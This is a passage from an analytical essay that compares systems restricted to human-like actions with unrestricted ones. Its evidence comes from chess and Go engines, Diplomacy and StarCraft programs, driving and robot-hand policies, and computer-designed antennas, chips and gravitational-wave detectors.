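Restricted search therefore recovered nearly 400 points that imitation had lost, and brought Allie level with its strong opponents. Allie did not far surpass them, but Zhang and colleagues were trying to match each opponent's strength, not to win as often as possible. Allie's value estimates also came entirely from human games, whereas the conjecture concerns an engine that is limited only in which moves it can choose and evaluates them as well as any machine can.

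Carlson's program, Matilda, comes closer to this. It predicts human moves by taking the 16 that Maia-3 ranks as most likely and scoring only those with Stockfish. The move a strong player chose was among the 16 in at least 99.7% of positions. For players rated above 2500, the chosen move was among the five most likely in 95% of positions.

Suppose an engine always played whichever of those five moves Stockfish rated highest. The human's own move would be among the five in 95% of positions, so in those positions the engine's choice would be at least as good by Stockfish's estimate. In Carlson's sample, players rated above 2800 chose the move Stockfish rated highest among the 16 candidates only 49% of the time. An engine that chose it every time would very probably beat all of them. This strongly supports the conjecture, although none of these studies included such a match.

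In the same data, Maia-3's top move was at least a pawn worse than Stockfish's in about 5% of positions. That is about two serious mistakes in a forty-move game. A little search helps so much because an engine can avoid these mistakes by switching to another common move.

Carlson also ran the experiment in Go. Search evidence raised the probability given to the moves professionals played by 1.8% for games from 2014–15 and 2.2% for games from 2025, a difference within the margin of error. So professionals were often finding moves that a search would favour even before AlphaGo. The evidence made almost no difference to predictions of amateurs' moves.

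### The gap to a full-strength engine

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) puts one version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's methods, at about 3050 Elo. If Allie without search is the baseline and this Leela is the unrestricted engine, a rough estimate is that Allie with search keeps (2528 − 2136)/(3050 − 2136), or 43%, of the gain in rating points, but only about 8% of the gain in expected score against Leela.

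These percentages are only a rough guide, because the ratings come from different scales. This Leela was also limited to 1,500 positions per move, and a full-strength engine would make the shares smaller. On the other hand, Allie searched far less than Leela and learned its judgement from people. The restriction to human-like moves therefore accounts for only part of the gap, and these figures aren't enough to determine how large a part.

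A cleaner test would match an unrestricted engine against a copy limited to moves above a set probability of human play, and repeat the match at several thresholds. The copy would also have to apply this limit to its own later moves when it searches. Stockfish scores Matilda's 16 candidates without restricting later moves, so it may overrate a human-like move that works only with a follow-up a human would be unlikely to play.

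Jacob and colleagues did not run such a match, and neither did Zhang and colleagues or Carlson, but the parts needed for one exist. In chess, Monroe and colleagues used the same network design for Maia-3 and Leela, which became more than 100 Elo points stronger and beat Stockfish in major tournaments. In Go, KataGo can already combine its superhuman search with its network for predicting human moves.

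Some evidence shows which good moves the restricted copy would miss. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) lists several kinds that people tend to overlook, including retreats, moves near the edge of the board, and quiet moves when a capture or check is available. In the study, Maia and Leela played as a team against Stockfish, with moves chosen at random from their suggestions. Maia suggested more captures and checks than Leela and fewer moves near the edge, but it did not suggest fewer retreats. If habits like these account for most of the loss, the restriction excludes moves that people would readily accept once they noticed them.

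All these programs restrict each move separately (a step restriction). Restricting the whole sequence of moves (a plan restriction) would be far tighter. A quantilizer that chose each of 40 moves with q = 0.5 could make a particular sequence up to 2^40 (about a trillion) times as likely as its human model would, while one that chose the whole sequence at once with the same q could at most double its probability. The chess results therefore show what a program can gain from many human-like steps, but they do not support the same optimism about human-like plans.

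### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go professionals adopted some of AlphaGo's moves after studying them, and teaching could reduce the loss in chess in the same way. AlphaZero is a good source of lessons because its ideas partly overlap with human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game. The overlap may be smaller in the deeper layers, where a network forms its final decisions. In another network of grandmaster strength, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones.

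Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not. They represented each idea as a direction v in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search rated best with weaker sequences it had explored. They then looked for a v satisfying

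v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t,

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's activity along the better and the weaker sequence. The idea is then at least as present throughout the better sequence as in the weaker one. For ideas about avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Many directions may fit, so they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which sets most of its entries to zero.

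To favour advanced ideas, the team used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They also required each idea to be teachable to another program. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the idea, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. Finally, they kept an idea only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

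Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving ideas, usually four puzzles for each of three or four ideas. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any verbal explanation, and tried new puzzles on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
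|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error of 0.12. If each idea counts as one observation, the mix of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The result is therefore less certain than they suggest, but still unlikely to be due to chance.

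Learning the ideas may not explain all of the improvement. The study had no comparison group working on unrelated positions, and the first round may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think players this strong already look for such moves routinely. The selection process also favoured ideas that at least one learner could pick up quickly, so the success rate probably overstates how teachable AlphaZero's play is as a whole.

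One puzzle shows that an unfamiliar idea can look ordinary. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could sacrifice the queen a few moves later and get the better position. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. Provoking a weakness is a familiar technique, but using it to prepare this sacrifice was surprising.

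Before the lessons, the grandmasters found a quarter of AlphaZero's moves, even though the team had selected ideas for their novelty. At q = 0.01, teaching raises the best performance a quantilizer can reach only for moves that such players would otherwise find less than one time in 100. Only one grandmaster attempted each set of puzzles, so the study cannot show how many of the missed moves were that rare.

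## Diplomacy, StarCraft II, driving and robot control

In chess and Go, a search kept close to human moves easily beats plain imitation, but nobody has shown it beating a full-strength engine. In some other fields, researchers have reported that systems kept close to human behaviour do better than unrestricted ones. A restriction only removes options, so it could not help a system that considered every option and judged each one correctly. If the restricted system does better, the unrestricted one must have missed good options or misjudged them.

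Systems miss good options when those options are very rare. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows a position in the board game Diplomacy where France stands well unless Austria finds one of exactly two replies. A random reply has about a one in a million chance of being one of them. A reply that is nearly right often achieves nothing, so a system learning by trial and error gets no signal that it is close. Records of human play lead the search to the right region because people ignore most of the pointless possibilities.

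Systems misjudge options when the outcome depends on how other people behave. Suppose two cars meeting on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. A system that practises only with copies of itself may settle on keeping left, never crash in practice and rate the habit as perfect. Among people who keep right 95% of the time, it would safely pass only one car in twenty. The system considered both options but misjudged keeping left because it assumed other drivers would behave like its copies. Driving as people expect would have avoided the mistake.

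Human data can bring both advantages without restricting what the system does. A designer can start the search from human examples and then let it consider any option, or use the examples to predict what other people will do without limiting the system's own choices. A gain from human data therefore supports restricting a system only if the restriction produced the gain.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 wins. Each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously. One unit can support another's attack, even an attack by a different player, but the support counts only if the two orders match exactly. The programs described here play the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves. In a draw, a player's score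 is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squared counts, so seven equally good players average 14.3%.

Jacob and colleagues' tree search for chess imposed a KL penalty indirectly, but their Diplomacy program includes one in its objective. On each turn, the program takes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from an imitation policy. It then repeatedly adjusts all seven players' choices until no player would gain much by changing their own. Each player tries to maximize their expected score minus λ times the KL divergence from the imitation policy, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, as β did for the hospital's timetables. Suppose one set of orders has an expected score one percentage point higher than another. After a long enough search at λ = 0.1, that lead multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under the imitation policy by only 1.1.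 At λ = 0.001, it multiplies the ratio by about 22,000.

The team measured how well each version predicted human orders in 226 games, and how it scored when playing alone against six copies of the imitation policy. With the strong penalty (λ = 0.1), the program predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With the weak penalty (λ = 0.001), it scored about 5% more than the same kind of search with no penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better.

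Jacob and colleagues also filled the seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs. The weakly penalized search averaged 32.9%, a penalty-free search 31.3% and the imitation policy 7.9%. The penalized search's gain over the imitation policy was 107% of the penalty-free search's gain. But each search's score has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the 1.6-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

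The penalty-free search was also heavily restricted. It chose from the same kind of shortlist, at most 30 sets of orders that a model of human play rated likely, when a player often has more than 10^20 available. Its estimates of who was winning also came from human games. The experiment shows that a mild preference for the likelier human-like options weakens play little, if at all, but because both programs were restricted, it can't show how much benefit is lost by excluding the other options.

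#### Programs trained without human games

Bakhtin and colleagues had by then trained a program, DORA, without any human games. They first tested it on a two-player version of Diplomacy with the same map and rules, in which France fights Austria. Against top human players, DORA averaged 78% over 26 games, after a correction for luck. So a program can find good moves among Diplomacy's enormous number of options without human examples.

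In the seven-player game, DORA did badly among programs that had learned from people. One DORA playing six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program based on human games, scored 11.0%, below the 14.3% expected of an equally strong player. Yet one SearchBot playing six DORAs scored only 1.1%. DORA had learned a way of playing that worked very well among its own copies and poorly with other players. Even when two versions of DORA were trained in the same way from different random starts, one version playing six copies of the other scored only between 3% and 8%.

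The two-player version is almost the same game without the need to cooperate, so the contrast suggests a failure of coordination. When two players attack a third, they must agree on who attacks and who supports. Either arrangement works, but only if both players choose it. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a program that began with human games and considered only human-like orders during its practice games. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, more than three times DORA's result, but only 3.2% against six DORAs.

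#### Diplodocus

The same group's next program, Diplodocus, learned by playing itself with a KL penalty that kept it near an imitation policy throughout training. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 200-game tournament in which two versions of Diplodocus played with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. The table also gives results from a separate test in which programs played only each other.

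| Program | Use of human games | Average score among programs | Average score among people | Tournament rank of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout training | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout training, weaker for some simulated players | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat an imitation policy | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32 |

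The ranking covers participants with at least five games and adjusts for the strength of their opponents. Each program played 50 games, so its score in games with people has a standard error of three or four points, which the paper acknowledges is too large to prove that Diplodocus beats the best human players. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much clearer. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

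DORA is a weak test of how well unrestricted play works among people, because it never trained with human-like players. BRBot is a better test. Its training did not penalize unusual moves, and its six opponents all played like the imitation policy. BRBot scored within four points of Diplodocus in the tournament, a gap that could be chance, but was ten points behind in games among programs. One reason it trailed is that it had learned to exploit blunders that the imitation policy makes but real players seldom do. A program with an accurate model of people and the freedom to choose any move would do at least as well as Diplodocus, but Bakhtin and colleagues had no such program to test.

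Diplodocus's own play was fairly loosely tied to human habits. Its search modelled the other players as anywhere from loosely to closely tied to those habits, with λ from 0.0001 to 0.1. For its own orders, after the opening turn, it used 0.0001. At that setting, a lead of a tenth of a percentage point multiplies the odds of choosing one set of orders over another by 22,000. Some restriction remained, because it picked from a shortlist shaped by its human-anchored training. But much of its advantage probably came from expecting other players to behave like people, which doesn't require the program to play like a person.

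Staying near human play throughout training also worked better than only starting from it. In the test among programs, one that started from human games and then learned freely scored 15%, barely more than DORA. Another that started the same way, but was limited to human-like proposed moves in its practice games, scored 20%.

### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a real-time computer game in which two sides each build an economy and an army and try to destroy the other. Neither side has anyone to cooperate with, so any benefit of human data should come mostly from guiding the search. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe DeepMind's AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar chooses among about 10^26 possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a ten-minute game.

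They illustrate the difficulty with a program that has learned to fight well with ground units. Aircraft would help it only if it followed a precise series of steps to build them and then used them skillfully. If it builds aircraft but uses them badly, it loses more often, so trial and error leads it back to ground units. It is very unlikely to find the whole series of steps by chance.

AlphaStar therefore used human games in several ways. It began as a policy trained to imitate human players. While it learned from games against other versions of itself, it was penalized whenever its action probabilities differed from that policy's. In some of these games it was also rewarded for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings. DeepMind measured each addition's contribution on an Elo scale where a program that never acts has a rating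 of 0.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then free learning | 1,020 |
| As above, with a penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| As above, with human strategies to follow in training | 1,540 |

Starting from imitation, learning with the penalty added 464 rating points, while learning without it added only 84. The penalized version should therefore win about 90% of its games against the other. Vinyals and colleagues attribute the benefit of human data to variety, because the program keeps practising many human styles instead of abandoning most of them early.

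The unrestricted system in this comparison is very weak. The version without human data was worse than the easiest built-in opponent tested, which had a rating of 418. Using that version to represent unrestricted search makes the share of gain kept meaningless, because the system that should be best is 787 points below imitation. Using the version that learned freely from a human start instead, the penalized version kept 552% of the gain. Such a large share is little evidence of how valuable inhuman strategies are, because the search that was free to find them evidently failed to do so.

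These tests also used one map, one pairing of the game's three races and a limited amount of training. A longer run might have found more without human help, and people can guide a search in other ways. Bakhtin and colleagues say that a program for Dota 2, a comparably complex game, relied on carefully designed intermediate rewards. DORA found new orders by starting with orders that already worked and changing those for a few neighbouring units. In two-player Diplomacy, this method earned it a rating of 1,023, compared with 956 when it tried random orders and 927 when it made no special effort to find new ones.

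The full AlphaStar, trained for 44 days, rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, while its imitation policy rated above 84%. It far outplayed the average person in its data even though its training penalized departures from human play. The penalty did not cap the probability of any action, so a quantilizer with the same human data might not have reached the same level.

DeepMind also limited AlphaStar's actions per minute to make the contest fair. Raising the limit made the program weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster versions learned to perfect small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies. A better learner would presumably have used the extra speed or ignored it.

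### Driving

Drivers have to coordinate with strangers. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained driving policies in a simulator, using human data only as a penalty on the policies' own behaviour. The simulator's scenes came from nine-second recordings of real traffic, and copies of the same policy controlled all the vehicles. Each vehicle received one point for reaching its destination and lost one for a collision or for leaving the road. Training ran for 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving.

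One policy learned from these rewards alone. The others also received a KL penalty for departing from an imitation policy, which the team had trained on a small sample of human driving. The smallest useful sample was 200recordings, totalling 30 minutes. Both kinds of policy started from scratch and practised in the same way, so the penalty accounts for the difference between them. In the main test, each policy controlled one car in 10,000 new scenes, while all other road users repeated their recorded movements.

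| Measure | No human data | 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| Trips completed without collision or leaving the road | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Trips with any collision | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Trips with a collision the policy caused | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Trips in which the car left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| Average length of trip | 3.8 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

With half an hour of human data, the policy caused a third as many collisions. The remaining collisions were also milder. In the team's severity analysis, the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the car left the road more than twice as often, so the number of successful trips stayed about the same. If most road departures are harmless, counting them as equal to crashes hides a real improvement, but the study measured severity only for collisions.

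The realism score compares the car's speed, position and distance from others with those of recorded drivers. It rose with 30 minutes of data but did not improve with more. The most realistic system in the study, a pure imitator trained on 52 days of driving, scored 0.755. It caused collisions on 1.6% of trips and completed only 65% successfully, so greater realism did not by itself make the driving better.

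An imitation policy trained on the same 30 minutes completed 37% of trips. The penalized policy therefore kept all of the gain over imitation in successful trips, but it was considerably slower than the unrestricted policy. Training reduced the value of a reward by 1% for each tenth of a second of delay, so arriving after 6.4 seconds was worth 23% less than arriving after 3.8. However, the penalized policy came closer to the kind of driving the designers wanted but had described only roughly. The unrestricted policy squeezed through narrow gaps and finished trips taken from nine-second recordings in under four seconds.

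The main test may overstate the benefit, because recorded traffic cannot brake or swerve to avoid the car. A car that travels much faster than the original driver will reach places where nobody has left room for it, and real drivers would sometimes react. On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the penalty cut the collisions caused from 4.9% to 2.6% against recorded traffic. Against simple simulated drivers who did react, it cut them from 3.8% to 2.8%, and about 89% of trips succeeded with or without it. Cornelisse and colleagues did not test any of the policies on a road.

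Their unrestricted policy was competent but not the best available. They describe GIGAFLOW, an earlier system that learned cautious, natural driving without human recordings by using nine separately tuned rewards and randomized conditions, but they did not include it in the comparison. Half an hour of human driving data clearly made up for a crude objective, but it may help much less when the objective is carefully written.

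### Robot control

The robot experiments restrict the system most severely. A simulated hand learned to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen into position and move a ball. People had demonstrated each task 25 times by remote control. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut most of these demonstrations into overlapping segments of up to nine consecutive actions. A neural network then compressed the segments into a small set of typical movements. With this method, called Macro Action Quantization (MAQ), the hand can only pick one of these movements, adapt it to the current situation and carry it out.

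MAQ is more like a plan restriction than a step restriction, because it fixes several actions at once. Unlike a quantilizer, it doesn't limit how often a movement is chosen, so the policy may choose the same one every time, even if people used it only once.

Guo and colleagues added the restriction to three standard learning methods. A year later, *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) introduced HiMAQ, which first sorts the movements into finer variants and then groups those variants. The table gives success rates averaged over the four tasks, where plain imitation succeeded 11% of the time.

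| Learning method | Unrestricted | MAQ | HiMAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, which uses no demonstrations | 19% | 28% | 32% |
| IQL, which learns from demonstrations and then practises | 14% | 39% | 68% |
| RLPD, which draws on demonstrations while it practises | 68% | 52% | 61% |

The restriction helped the two weak learners and hurt the strong one, so the first two rows alone don't show that human-like movement improves performance in general. RLPD was by far the best unrestricted method, and it kept 72% of its gain over imitation when restricted with MAQ and 88% with HiMAQ. Unrestricted RLPD also learns from human demonstrations, but its hand movements don't have to be human-like. Its lead over SAC suggests that much of the benefit of human examples is available without the restriction, although the two methods differ in other ways.

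HiMAQ, which also keeps to recorded human movement, recovered more than half of what RLPD lost under MAQ. That part of the loss probably came from compressing human movement too crudely, and better compression might recover more. The figures are uncertain because each is an average over only three training runs per task. In the hammer task, where RLPD's success fell from 100% to 56% under MAQ, the standard deviation between runs was 37 points.

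HiMAQ with IQL averaged 68% success, matching the best unrestricted average. This may slightly overstate how well the restricted method performs, because IQL had an extra million training steps on the demonstrations before it began to practise, and Luqman and colleagues chose the number of fine variants for each method by comparing results on the same four tasks. Doubling the number of variants raised IQL's success on the hammer task from 27% to 87%. Still, the result shows that a robot hand limited to human movements can perform nearly as well as an unrestricted one.

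Success with MAQ and RLPD rose from 25% with single actions to 52% with segments of nine, even though longer segments leave the policy fewer decisions. A long segment contains coordination that the policy would otherwise have to learn, such as closing the fingers while the wrist turns. But HiMAQ's success rate fell from 61% to 56% when Luqman and colleagues extended the segments from nine actions to twelve.

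In the door task, unrestricted RLPD found a technique that a demonstrator would be unlikely to use. It pressed the handle with the back of the hand while pulling, without gripping it. This worked 96% of the time, compared with 93% for MAQ's ordinary grip, so the inhuman technique gained only three percentage points. Guo and colleagues also showed 19 people pairs of videos, one of a human demonstration and one of a trained policy. Viewers mistook MAQ with RLPD for the human 39% of the time, compared with 24% for RLPD alone.

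The effect of the restriction varied with how well the unrestricted learner, RLPD, performed. In the ball task, RLPD succeeded 14% of the time, and the restricted learner HiMAQ raised this to 23%. In the hammer task, RLPD succeeded every time, while the best restricted policy reached 87%. If this pattern holds as learning methods improve, restricting robots to human-like movement will raise success rates in fewer tasks and lower them in more.

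## Antennas, radio chips and gravitational-wave detectors designed by computer

Unrestricted search can work very well in hardware design. Engineers understand electromagnetism and optics well enough to simulate how an antenna or optical instrument will perform, so a computer can try millions of designs without anyone having to build them. A design's performance also doesn't depend on how others behave, as it can in games or driving.

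Computers have produced several hardware designs that look nothing like human work and outperform it. However, researchers usually compare the computer's best design with an existing conventional one. A system restricted to human-like designs should do better than a typical conventional design, because it could compare thousands of designs that engineers might have drawn and choose one of the best. The gap between the computer's design and a typical conventional one is therefore an upper limit on the benefit lost through the restriction.

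### The Space Technology 5 antenna

In 2006, NASA launched three satellites, each about half a metre across, for its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. Each satellite had one antenna on top and one underneath. Each antenna had to fit inside a cylinder 15 cm high and 15 cm wide, weigh less than 165 grams and send a strong signal over a wide range of angles.

The mission's contractor, a laboratory at New Mexico State University, used conventional methods and produced a quadrifilar helix, which has four wires wound around a common axis. A NASA team worked on the same problem independently, using an evolutionary algorithm. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, describe how it worked. Each candidate antenna was a set of drawing instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle". The program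 started with 200 random candidates and scored each one with a standard electromagnetic simulator. It then altered and combined the better candidates to make a new generation, and repeated the process. The score was

F = v × g × o,

where v rises when the antenna reflects power back instead of radiating it, g rises with the total shortfall in signal strength across the required directions, and o rises with the number of directions in which the signal is too weak. The program looked for the lowest F. Because nobody can bend wire perfectly, it scored each candidate several times with small random errors in the angles and thicknesses, and counted only the worst result. SpaceNews' *NASA artificial intelligence (AI) software* puts the computing time for the first design at about 10 hours.

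That design had four identical branching arms. NASA then moved the mission to a lower orbit, so the antenna also had to send a signal straight up, where the signals from the four arms cancelled out. The team changed the program to evolve a single arm without branches and had a new antenna in less than a month. It flew on the mission and was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

Linden, Hornby and colleagues compared pairs of antennas on a model of the satellite.

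| Antennas on the satellite | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two helices | 38% |
| One helix and one evolved antenna | 80% |
| Two evolved antennas | 93% |

The evolved antenna also took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix.

The 55-point gain in efficiency is large, but the helix is only one design from one laboratory. If NASA had picked the best of a hundred laboratories' designs, the gap might have been much smaller. The helix's designers also tried to provide an especially strong signal close to the horizon, which the mission's managers had said they would like, while the evolutionary program optimized only for the official minimum. The measured signal patterns that Linden and colleagues published with this comparison also came from a different evolved antenna than the one that flew.

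Lohn and colleagues say that expert designers would probably not have produced the first evolved antenna. The chance that engineers would design the crooked wire that flew is better measured by how often they would draw something close to it than by the probability of its exact shape. Lengths and angles vary continuously, so any exact shape has zero probability, even that of the helix. Engineers would probably draw something close to the crooked wire very rarely, because they can't tell in advance how well an irregular bend will work.

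The answer changes if the base distribution covers engineers' actions rather than the designs they draw. Researchers had been evolving antennas by computer since the early 1990s, so running such a program was fairly ordinary for an antenna specialist in 2003. A restriction that counts "run an evolutionary search and build the result" as a human-like action would allow the crooked wire. But it would also allow almost anything else the search might find, much as cheaters' moves in the Lichess records would bring an engine's choices into a model of human chess.

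Limiting the search to human-like designs would have added little safety. The main risk with an antenna is that it will not work, and NASA could check this before launch by measuring its signal in a test chamber.

### Radio chips

Phones, car radars and satellites use radio-frequency chips to send and receive signals. Engineers still design these chips largely by hand, normally starting with a familiar arrangement of parts, such as coils and transmission lines, and adjusting the dimensions until the chip behaves as required. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads a chip design group at Princeton, says this approach leaves designers "limited to the human imagination" (Princeton University, *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*, 2025).

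His group uses inverse design, which starts from the required behaviour and searches for a metal pattern that produces it. Simulating the electromagnetic field around one pattern takes a long time, and a search may need to try an enormous number of patterns. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) describes the group's solution, a neural network that learns to predict how any flat metal structure on a chip will transmit and reflect signals at different frequencies. The search uses these quick predictions instead of the simulator.

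The layouts look random, and Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes Sengupta comparing one amplifier to a QR code. Sengupta's group built an amplifier with a network-designed output structure that worked from 30 to 94 gigahertz with an efficiency of 16% to 24.7%. Liu, Karahan and Sengupta report that this frequency range was wider than that of any published silicon amplifier of its type with a peak efficiency above 20%.

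This is a harder comparison than NASA's, because the amplifier had to beat the best of many human designs. But it is a record for only one property. Another amplifier might be more efficient or more powerful over a narrower range, which is all that many uses need.

An engineer would almost never draw one of these patterns. A 20-by-20 grid on a chip, with each square either metal or empty, allows 2^400 patterns, or about 10^120. If an engineer had one chance in 10^50 of drawing the best one, a quantilizer would need a cut-off of 10^−50 to choose it reliably, which would make the guarantee against harm worthless. By comparison, AlphaGo's move 37 needed a cut-off of only one in 10,000.

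But a hardware designer usually wants a certain level of performance, not a certain pattern, and many patterns may perform equally well. The relevant chance is therefore the chance of drawing any design that performs well enough. If engineers had published 100 comparable amplifiers and none performed as well as the new one, that chance could still be as high as two or three in 100, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then find a design just as good. The chance could also be practically zero, so the layout's strange appearance is weak evidence of how much performance the restriction would lose.

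The method also does in hours what used to take skilled designers weeks, according to *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025), a Princeton announcement carried by Wireless Design Online. A system restricted to conventional layouts could probably keep much of this time saving, because a network that predicts the behaviour of any flat structure can evaluate those layouts just as quickly.

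Sengupta says in the same announcement that the AI sometimes includes elements that don't work, and that human designers must fix them. He also says that people "cannot really understand" the structures, so a rule that engineers must understand each layout would exclude these designs. The engineers instead rely on measuring the finished chip.

Other groups have recently built hardware in similar ways. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*, used a neural network and an evolutionary algorithm to design a grid-like structure that combines the output of an amplifier's two halves. The finished amplifier had a measured peak efficiency of 51–63% between 1.9 and 2.5 gigahertz. In August, the University of Waterloo announced a 10-watt amplifier in *Automated design framework delivers a GaN power amplifier* (2026). The design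 program was given no circuit template and evolved both the arrangement and values of the parts. The group then built and tested the result.

These prototypes show that computer-designed layouts work outside the simulator. They are weaker evidence of how much an unfamiliar layout improves efficiency, which also depends on the transistors, output power and frequency range. A better test would have a computer design a circuit with the same transistors and specification, using only conventional layouts.

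Engineers can test a chip thoroughly in the laboratory before anyone relies on it, but they might still miss a fault that appears only after years of use, or interference at a frequency they did not check. An unfamiliar layout may be more likely to have such faults, because engineers have less experience of how it fails. But they can widen the tests to look for known kinds of fault, which would sacrifice far less performance than rejecting every unfamiliar layout.

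### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime from events such as black hole collisions. The LIGO detectors in the United States measure them by splitting a laser beam, sending the two halves along four-kilometre arms at right angles and comparing the light that returns. Physicists have improved this layout for decades by adding mirrors and other devices in carefully chosen places. Their proposed next-generation detector is called Voyager.

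In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for entirely different layouts. By their count, ten mirrors and beam splitters can form over 100 million arrangements, each with its own distances, reflectivities and other settings. *Generative Optical Design*, a later account from the same project by Caltech Experimental Gravity, estimates that people have explored about ten fundamentally different layouts in 60 years.

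Because searching the arrangements one at a time would be impractical, the team created a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter or one-way optical device surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror almost fully transparent effectively removes it, so the computer can change the layout by gradually adjusting numbers. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these numbers. The search program, Urania, started with thousands of random settings and improved 1,000 at a time, returning more often to the ones that did well. It also removed parts that had no effect. The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

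To make the comparison fair, the team also let a computer retune more than 50 settings of Voyager for each type of signal, without changing its layout. This is close to a restricted search, because the layout stays human and the computer optimizes everything else. For broadband signals, the best new design was up to 6.8 times as sensitive as the original Voyager and 4.2 times as sensitive as the retuned version, so retuning multiplied sensitivity by about 1.6 (6.8/4.2). If the original Voyager is treated as plain imitation, retuning kept a gain of 0.6 out of a possible 5.8, or roughly 10%.

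| Signal | Frequency range | New designs that beat retuned Voyager | Best gain over original Voyager | Best gain over retuned Voyager | Share kept by retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband | 20–5,000 Hz | 7 | 6.8 times | 4.2 times | 11% |
| Mergers of the earliest black holes | 10–30 Hz | 10 | 9.5 times | 2.2 times | 39% |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 3 | 5.0 times | 4.0 times | 6% |
| After neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 39 | 9.0 times | 5.3 times | 9% |

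The designs in the table add up to 59, although Krenn and colleagues usually give the total as 50.

The shares are only approximate, because each row gives the largest gain over the original and the largest gain over the retuned version, and these may occur at different frequencies. A restricted search could also choose among all the layouts that physicists have proposed, not just Voyager's, so it might keep more of the gain.

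The average gains are smaller than the peak gains. The best supernova design is on average 1.6 times as sensitive as retuned Voyager, and the best design for neutron-star mergers is 4.1 times as sensitive. But a detector that senses signals from four times as far away covers about 64 times the volume of space. Krenn and colleagues estimate that the supernova design could detect 3.8 times as many events, and the merger design 68.7 times as many.

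#### Explaining the designs

The team simplified three of the designs, for broadband, supernova and neutron-star signals, and worked out how they function. In LIGO, one laser feeds both arms through a central beam splitter. In most of the designs the team examined, light enters the arms from the side, and a beam splitter sits at the corner where the arms meet. The broadband design can therefore use two 36-watt lasers instead of Voyager's single 152-watt one. The supernova design sends light between two 10-gram mirrors that move when the light pushes on them, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise.

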